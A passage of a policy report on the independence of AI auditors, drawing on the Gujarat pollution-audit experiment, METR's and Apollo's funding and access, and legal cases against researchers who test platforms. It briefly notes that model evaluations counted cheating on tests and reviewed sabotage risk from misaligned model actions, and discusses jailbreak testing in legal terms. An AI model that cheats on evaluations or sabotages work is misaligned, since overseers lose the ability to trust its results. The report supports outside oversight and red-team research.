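Penalties work badly on small firms. A firm with $5 million can't lose $20 million, so a large fine may deter it less than the amount suggests. Consulting income compromises an auditor even more than audit fees alone, because an auditor who reports honestly risks losing both.

The model treats the whole fee as profit. If wages and computing take 70 per cent of it, honesty costs the auditor $1.2 million, and a detection rate just above 6 per cent is enough. But an auditor known for harsh reports may also lose other clients, which would raise the cost. Only a few companies build frontier models, so they could all know an auditor's reputation.

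### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test of these incentives, a field experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

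The system had serious safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. At these prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

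The sample had 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
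4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants so they could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

#### False reports

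Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, but 59 per cent of readings in the back-checks exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they looked compliant without being suspiciously low. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while back-checkers found 19 per cent in that range.

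Under the old system, auditors reported that about 84 per cent of readings across all the pollutants met the standard, while back-checkers found that about 56 per cent did. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. It didn't end false reporting, and for suspended particles the auditors' readings still bunched below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

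Changing auditors' incentives achieved a great deal in Gujarat. Earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try. If that were the whole story, changing the incentives would have achieved little. But the auditors in Gujarat were often inventing numbers, and an AI evaluator who sincerely gives a friendly company the benefit of the doubt may be harder to correct.

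#### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the smaller difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap.

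The share of readings within legal limits barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits gave plants a reason to clean up because the regulator read the reports and had the power to punish violations.

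#### Which part worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution at the affected plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else could have changed then. Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks helped too. Once engineers had checked one of a firm's plants under the old system, the firm reported more accurately at other such plants.

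The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor paid a fixed fee from a central pool still benefits from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose their auditor. Random assignment won't produce real measurements if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor might take both the higher fee and a bribe.

### What transfers to AI

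The experiment shows that who assigns, pays and checks an auditor can change what the same auditor reports. Qualifications and rotation alone may not be enough, since Gujarat already had both when its auditors were inventing readings.

The back-checks will be hardest to copy, because many of the most important findings in AI audits are judgments. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit. In AI, a second team can rerun a fixed set of questions on the same model, confirm that test records exist, or check that customers are using the version the auditor examined. The developer would have to preserve that version and its settings, which any audit contract could reasonably require. But METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how they counted cheating, so a second team could have repeated every test and still preferred either number in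 good faith.

Disagreement between auditors is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. In a study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply a written health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent. AI auditors could also become more consistent by agreeing before the tests how to score cheating, refusals and failed runs. Anyone who later departed from the agreed method would at least have to explain why.

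Back-checks and random assignment work less well when there are few audits and few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants. A firm that falsified ten visits, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, had an 89 per cent chance that engineers would check at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that falsified all three of its frontier audits in a year would have only a 49 per cent chance of being checked. An overseer of AI audits would therefore need to re-check a much larger share of them, or part of every one. Random assignment also makes less difference when only two or three evaluators have the skills and security arrangements for a job.

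Finally, Gujarat's plants had to let the auditor in, but an AI developer can usually refuse access to an assigned evaluator it doesn't like, which makes the assignment non-binding.

### Dependence without a fee

METR avoids one of the four dependencies almost entirely, because it takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. Donors promised about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and, when it assesses companies, disclosing any that remain in the assessment.

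METR accepts free use of developers' models (free tokens) for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that this free access was one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's rule on donations is stricter now than it was then, when it was open to some donations from individual employees of AI companies.

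METR's reliance on developers for access is probably a bigger problem than its reliance on them for tokens. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could pay for a good deal of ordinary model use, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, its raw chain of thought or the company's internal records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three without company involvement were on DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR had already said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its future as an evaluator would depend partly on whether frontier companies were keen to give it access.

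METR took no payment for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, but the need for good working relationships still influenced its decision to leave out some unflattering claims, which it considered weak and marginal. A careful editor might have cut them anyway, but this pressure could bias reports in companies' favor, because a company is unlikely to end a partnership over weakly supported praise. Readers also can't see what METR removed, so they have to trust its opinion that the claims were unimportant. METR deserves credit for volunteering this, and evaluators who disclose nothing may face just as much pressure.

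METR's reviews of Anthropic show a similar ambiguity on a smaller scale. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and raised two major objections to Anthropic's evidence. After Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, METR downgraded one criticism from significant to minor and dropped another. A good reviewer changes its mind when it gets better information, and METR marked both changes, but outsiders can't judge whether the changes were justified because the information stayed private.

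There is also evidence that an outside auditor can criticize a company and keep working with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's list of publications shows that Anthropic continued to work with METR later that year.

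So an evaluator doesn't always lose access after an adverse report, and the 40 per cent in the model may be too high for a company that values a reputation for openness. But criticism of weak evidence harms a developer much less than a finding that would delay a product. Evaluators that developers have quietly dropped would also be hard to count. METR's confidentiality policy covers relationships with developers (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), so an outsider who noticed that METR had stopped testing a company's models might not be able to find out why.

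Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks for a fair market fee. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but the auditor in the fee model could follow all of them and still have a $4 million incentive to soften its report, because next year's fee might depend on this year's result.

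Apollo has nonetheless complained publicly that OpenAI narrowed a pilot project. So paid evaluators can speak up, but being paid doesn't guarantee them the access they need.

### Which remedies address which dependency

| Remedy | Choice of auditor | Payment | Scope | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No effect if the company still chooses | Breaks the direct link | No effect | No effect |
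| Assignment by a third party | Removes the company's choice | Helps if the fee is fixed | Helps if the third party also sets the scope | Helps only if the company must admit the auditor |
| Rotation | Limits how long a choice lasts | Makes renewal worth less | No effect | Ends it on a schedule, whatever the auditor finds |
| Accreditation | Narrows the list | Gives the auditor something to lose | Can set a minimum | No effect |
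| Ban on selling other services | No effect | Removes the extra income at stake | No effect | No effect |
| Disclosure | Exposes the problem | Exposes the problem | Exposes the problem | Exposes the problem if it covers refusals and withdrawals |

**Pooled funding and assignment** should be combined. Developers could pay into a common fund, which a regulator or an independent board could use to hire an auditor for each of them. Raji and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement. They also propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Research suggests that these inspections raised audit quality partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market. In the fee model, such a board would make dishonest audits more likely to be detected, and assignment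 would reduce what auditors lose by reporting honestly.

Whoever controls the fund would gain influence over the auditors. METR's donors already provide something like pooled funding, and a donor who gives because they fear losing control of AI might be more interested in alarming findings than reassuring ones. Having several funders with different views would reduce this risk. A developer should be able to object to an assigned auditor for a stated reason, such as recent work for a rival, but not to keep objecting until it gets the auditor it wants.

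**Auditor rotation** has weaker evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before, and an evaluator who works on site may also make friends with the staff. But Raji and colleagues report that rotating the lead partner in financial audits brought few benefits, apart from more corrected accounts in the first two years. A new auditor also has to learn the company's systems, which is expensive when an AI audit depends on knowing the logs, the training process and which engineers to ask.

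A guaranteed term would make rotation more effective. In the fee model, an auditor who must leave in three years but could be dropped sooner still stands to lose about $1 million by being honest. If the company also can't end the contract early because of a finding, the auditor has no future income from that client to protect, though it might still want to please other developers. Gujarat's three-year limit left the same gap, since an auditor with a reputation for leniency could always find another plant to audit.

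Some supporters of accreditation have a commercial interest in it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the September 2026 White House accord calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would bring it customers and could keep out competitors that lack the credential. ForHumanity has a similar interest through its course.

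Their interest doesn't make them wrong. Raji and colleagues, who are academics, also support training, common standards and accreditation, and they want public interest groups, law firms and journalists to be eligible as well as universities. They are much less sure about government licensing, because it tends to reduce the supply of services and several studies found that it didn't improve quality. A credential's design matters more than its existence. An exam about management paperwork would favour assurance firms over people who know how to make a model fail. Accreditation helps most if the accrediting body re-checks auditors' work and withdraws the credential from those who mislead. The US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a food supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness.

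**Bans on selling other services** are easier to justify. Desai gives the example of a firm evaluating controls it helped to design. Such a firm would be judging its own work. A ban would not cover every conflict of this kind. METR prototyped an approach for matching safeguards to a model's measured abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. METR sold them nothing, but it has an intellectual stake in the approach when it assesses such a policy. Disclosure is probably enough there, because a rule against auditing anything one has influenced would exclude many of the few people who understand the subject.

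**A fixed scope** can come from a regulator or a standard instead of the company, but it can also be too narrow. Gerchick et al. (2025) examined 116 bias audits under New York City's law on hiring software and noted that even some auditors who had done such audits argued that they were not holistic evaluations. A minimum list of tests, plus a share of the budget that auditors can spend on anything they find suspicious, would guard against both company control of the scope and a scope that is too narrow.

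**Disclosure** is the easiest remedy, and a company can adopt it now. An audit report can state who chose the auditor, who paid, what the company refused to show and what other business the two have together. Raji and colleagues suggest a public register of audits with at least a summary of each. They cite evidence that auditors publicly recognized for accuracy later produce more accurate audits, especially when they have conflicts of interest. Publication also has drawbacks. Restaurant hygiene grades, for example, became inflated and diverted inspectors from more serious hazards. The US accounting board keeps some defects in a firm's work confidential if the firm fixes them within a year, a compromise that might suit AI auditors.

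The most useful disclosure about continued access would be a public register of each time a developer invites an evaluator, refuses one, cuts an engagement short or doesn't renew it, with both sides' reasons. Companies now rarely have to disclose these decisions. The register wouldn't stop a company from dropping an evaluator after a harsh report, but it would make the decision public.

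## How independent researchers are blocked, sued or discredited

A developer can close an independent researcher's account, sue her, or persuade readers that her results are wrong, even though she has no audit contract for it to cancel.

### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, which usually include a usage policy listing forbidden requests. Safety tests often consist of such requests. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it, and one testing whether its safeguards work has to try to break them.

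*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies and found that the terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited many of the tests that had exposed weaknesses in AI models. The terms also allowed companies to close researchers' accounts without explanation or sue them. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise.

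Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, the image-generation company Midjourney. They kept most of the cases anonymous, but one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had spoken publicly about his. He had shown that Midjourney's software could reproduce copyrighted images, and the company suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

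It is hard to know how much research such policies prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with people who already did this work, so they missed anyone who had given up or never started. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But even researchers who kept their accounts had changed what they studied. Some picked milder problems or shared findings only with close contacts. Others preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking the loss of an account. This helps explain why outsiders may know least about the products that most need checking.

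A company can also discourage tests without banning anyone. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed warnings to users who had tried to make its new o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, ran Mozilla's AI bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws. He complained that the warning hindered his safety testing.

#### The rules in 2026

In 2026, standard contracts still gave companies broad powers. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six restricted what users could enter and what they could do with the output, and all six prohibited reverse engineering, with some special cases. Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how it functions, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* uses the term for what outside auditors do when they infer a system's behaviour from its answers. A company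 might not apply the ban to ordinary testing, but a cautious university lawyer could easily conclude that the ban covers it.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as they stood in November 2025 and found substantial variation. A researcher who sends the same prompts to five models may therefore break some providers' terms but not others'. Some companies now promise not to punish certain good-faith tests, and HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* provides standard wording for such a promise.

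Companies also make mistakes when they enforce their rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse". He had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software in his own Samsung television. He lost access to about $500 in credit, and the case caused an outcry online. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account and apologised. An OpenAI researcher said such blocks were mostly accidental because it is hard to separate harmful work from harmless work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026) covered similar restrictions on users of Anthropic's Claude Code.

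@log4j wasn't testing the model, so his case doesn't show a company silencing an auditor. But a researcher who tests whether a model will help with hacking sends requests that look far more suspicious than his. If OpenAI's system wrongly treated a television owner as an attacker, it could easily do the same to her, and she may have fewer followers to complain on her behalf.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

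Facebook's dispute with New York University (NYU) is the best-documented case of a platform blocking an outside audit. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed each volunteer and Facebook's explanation of why that person had seen them. Facebook's public archive of political ads omitted much of the targeting information, and it also missed ads that Facebook had failed to recognise as political. The researchers could check the archive against the volunteers' copies, and they published results on a site called Ad Observatory.

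In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to shut down the extension and delete the data, but they refused. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad archive's data interface and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost access because they got their data through the project.

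Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who hadn't consented, and linked the ban to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had reason to be careful, because an academic's quiz app had once collected data on up to 87 million of its users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and most of those users had never installed the app. That scandal led to the FTC order and a $5 billion penalty.

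However, the people who hadn't agreed this time were mainly advertisers, whose names already appeared on their ads. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends. Two days after the ban, a senior FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order hadn't required the ban.

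Facebook had offered the researchers a dataset, but an auditor who accepts data from the company has to trust that it is complete. In September 2021 it emerged that another dataset, which Facebook had given to academics, left out about half of its American users. Facebook called this a technical error and apologised. A researcher in Italy had noticed the omission by comparing the data with a separate Facebook report, which was possible only because the company had released both.

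Companies can also block many researchers at once by closing a data interface or withdrawing a model. *Addressing the regulatory gap* notes that Twitter became the most studied social network because its interface was open to anyone. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Meta shut its CrowdTangle data tool in August 2024. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw its Codex programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted about 100 academic papers that had used Codex and pointed out that nobody could reproduce their results without it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access.

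### What a tester can be sued for

A company that wants to sue a tester in the United States has three main legal arguments. Courts have narrowed all three, but not enough to fully protect people who test AI.

#### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Offenders can face prosecution, and victims can sue. For years it was unclear whether someone exceeded their access just by breaking a website's terms of service.

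In 2016 a group of researchers, including Christian Sandvig, sued the US government over the threat of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for breaking websites' terms of service. Two of them wanted to create fake job seeker and employer accounts to test whether hiring websites discriminated, but the websites' terms banned false accounts. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking such terms wasn't a crime under the act. He dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

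The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, which he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court decided by six votes to three that he hadn't exceeded his access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

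A researcher who sends forbidden prompts from an open account probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because she is misusing access she already has, like the police sergeant in Van Buren v. United States. She may violate it if the company closes her account and she opens another under a different name. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company called Power Ventures broke the act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

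Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Private companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. After the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its product to get the evidence. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company can make the same accusation about research into its model's behaviour.

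#### Breach of contract

Terms of service are still a contract even where computer-fraud law no longer applies. hiQ, a data company, collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably didn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

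Researchers can sometimes avoid being bound by a platform's terms by not logging in. In January 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public posts while logged out. AI testers can rarely do this because the leading models generally require an account. Their better defence is that a company must show a recoverable loss from the breach, and a few thousand chatbot questions, paid for at the normal price, cause almost no loss.

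#### Getting round technical protections

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Someone who breaks encryption to copy a model's weights would be an obvious target. It is much less clear whether the law covers a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safeguards.

In 2004 one appeals court ruled that a company suing someone for bypassing an access control must show some connection to copyright infringement. Another ruled that year that a measure doesn't control access if people can reach the work without bypassing it. A tester could argue that she already had permission to use the model and that its refusal to discuss poison protects no one's copyright. But in 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that no connection to infringement is needed. Exemptions protect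 some security research, but not every test of a model's behaviour.

Under this law, a court can also award damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each act, without proof of any loss. If a judge treated every jailbreak as a separate act, a researcher who sent 1,000 of them could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. This seems unlikely, but a university that has to approve the research may not want to take the risk.

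### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful posts on social media, shows how much even a weak claim can cost. In February 2023, CCDH reported that ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated on Twitter could earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had collected 9,615 public tweets from those accounts with a tool that used Twitter's search function. X sued that July, claiming that CCDH's publications had driven away advertisers and cost the company at least tens of millions of dollars.

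X claimed that CCDH had broken the terms of service by collecting the tweets automatically. It also accused CCDH of computer fraud and of interfering with a contract, because CCDH had used another organisation's login to get X's data from Brandwatch, an analytics company. X did not sue for defamation, which would have put the accuracy of the reports in dispute.

In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Judge Breyer dismissed every claim, writing that "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X had conceded that it would have had no damages to claim if the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had collected the tweets and published nothing. Breyer ruled that a company can't use a contract claim to recover losses caused by criticism while avoiding the stricter rules of defamation law. He also found that CCDH couldn't have foreseen those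 losses when it accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, years before Musk bought the company and restored suspended accounts.

X then asked to add the cost of staff time spent investigating the data collection. Breyer refused because CCDH had collected only public tweets and its report had already explained how, so he couldn't see what X needed to investigate. According to the digital rights group EFF, which supported CCDH in court, the computer-fraud claim failed because X hadn't shown a loss the act covers, such as technical harm to data or computers.

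Breyer didn't decide whether CCDH had broken the terms or whether a ban on automated collection is invalid when it obstructs research in the public interest. An AI company could therefore have a stronger case than X if it could prove actual costs, for example because a tester had overloaded its servers. It could also set the damages in its terms, as X did in late 2024, when it began to demand $15,000 for every million posts that someone views in a day beyond the first million. CCDH's 9,615 tweets would have fallen far below that limit, but larger studies might exceed it.

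CCDH won under a California law against suits meant to silence public debate, which gives defendants an early decision and lets them recover legal fees. MediaPost's *Anti-Hate Speech Group Seeks Reimbursement From Musk For Failed Lawsuit* reported that CCDH asked for $318,158 for about 500 hours of work on that part of the case alone. If a small nonprofit thought a critical report had a 5 per cent chance of provoking such a suit, its expected cost would be about $16,000. Even if it later recovered everything, it would have to find the money first. In a CCDH statement, the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, accused X of trying to keep the case in court for as long as possible to run up costs.

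X denies that it is attacking speech. It argued on appeal that its claims concern unlawful access to data, and that CCDH is an activist group that manipulated the data to damage X's business, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that at the hearing on 30 September 2026, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* page lists the appeal as awaiting a decision, more than three years after X sued.

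American protections may not help a researcher whom a company sues abroad. X has also sued Media Matters, another watchdog, in Ireland. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing that case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

A company can impose legal costs on critics without suing them. During its court fight with Musk in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. That was a fair question about groups that had intervened in the case, which the Midas Project had not. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said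 insurers then refused to cover the organisation because of the subpoena.

### Amazon and the facial-analysis audit

Most companies respond to an unwelcome audit with a press statement rather than a lawsuit. They may say that the auditor tested an old version, used the product incorrectly or measured the wrong thing. These objections work well because they are sometimes correct.

The Gender Shades study tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ in 2017. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on the same 1,270 photographs of politicians from Africa and Europe, and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named. They published the results in January 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The table shows how often each product got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong.

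| Company | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's result for darker-skinned women came from about 270 photographs, so the margin of error was roughly six percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap between the two groups.

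Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud business, called the conclusions false and misleading. He made three main objections.

First, he said that guessing someone's gender is different from identifying them, which is what police forces use the software for. This is true, and the audit couldn't show how often Amazon's software would lead police to the wrong person. But Amazon also sold gender classification, which the audit measured directly.

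Wood also said that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had updated the software in November 2018. The dates support him, but outsiders can test only what is on sale at the time, and studies take months to publish. A company that updates its products often can therefore nearly always make this objection. He reported that Amazon had run the new version on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. That might have answered the criticism if Amazon had released the images and the error rate for darker-skinned women so that readers could check the result.

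His third objection concerned confidence scores, the software's estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. Amazon advised police to accept only matches with a score of at least 99 per cent, so a test that ignores the scores may count mistakes that a careful customer would have discarded. However, a sheriff's office in Oregon that used the software told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold. Researchers would have needed records from Amazon or its customers to find out whether that was typical.

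In June 2020 Amazon stopped selling the software to police for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. The first ban came during nationwide protests over police violence, so it can't be attributed to the audit alone.

The effect on the first three companies is clearer. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points in little more than a year. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, still had error rates close to those the other three had started with. This suggests that the gains did not come from industry-wide progress alone, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The named companies also knew which kind of test to prepare for, so they may have fixed this task and neglected others. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that publishing a company's name with its results can make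 it fix a product.

### Northpointe and the COMPAS scores

Two sides can also agree on the data but disagree about what it means. American courts have used Northpointe's COMPAS software to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who weren't, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants.

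Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure, because a judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right. By that standard, high scores were nearly as accurate for one race as for the other. Among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were charged again.

Both calculations were correct. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how they fit together:

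false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* is the share of people with high scores who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In ProPublica's data, *p* was about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If *v* were 60 per cent and *m* were 35 per cent for both groups, the tool would wrongly flag about 45 per cent of Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 28 per cent of white defendants who didn't. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make *v*, *m* and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged all equal across groups.

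Northpointe was right that unequal false positive rates don't prove that its scores meant different things for different races, but this doesn't show that the scores were fair. A defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care how often the tool wrongly flags people like him. Whether to prioritize equal false positive rates or scores that mean the same thing for every race is a moral choice that neither side's data could settle.

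ProPublica had published its data and code, so Northpointe could check the analysis and outsiders could check the work of both. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset. The mistake inflated the reoffending rates and the figures that Northpointe had relied on, but it didn't affect the false positive rates in ProPublica's main finding.

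One part of the dispute depended on information that only Northpointe had. ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after it accounted for factors such as age and criminal record. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argued in 2020 that this estimate relied on a mistaken assumption about how COMPAS uses age. They couldn't establish whether race had any further influence on the scores, because Northpointe kept the formula secret.

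An AI tester can follow ProPublica's example by publishing her prompts, the model's answers, the dates and its exact version, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss her results as a misunderstanding. But if she publishes a working jailbreak, criminals can use it to get past the safeguards. If she withholds it, the company can say that nobody has been able to reproduce her finding.

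## Safe harbour clauses and access rights for outside researchers

A researcher who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot recommend lethal doses has probably broken the company's terms of service. A legal safe harbour is a promise, or a law, that protects her from legal action if she tested in good faith and kept to stated conditions. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend her account for such tests, with a way to appeal if the company does so anyway. She needs both because a company that doesn't sue her can still suspend her account before she finishes her study.

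Longpre and colleagues drafted model wording for both promises in March 2024, after seeing researchers lose their accounts. They adapted it from computer security, where software companies have long published vulnerability disclosure policies on what outside hackers may attack and how to report what they find. Many companies also promise not to sue hackers who comply.

### The parts of a clause

A safe harbour clause first has to define whom it protects. Longpre and colleagues would protect anyone who follows the rules, regardless of employer. This would cover artists and journalists, whom a requirement for academic credentials would exclude. But testers can't be sure in advance that they are protected, because they may have to justify their conduct afterwards, possibly in court.

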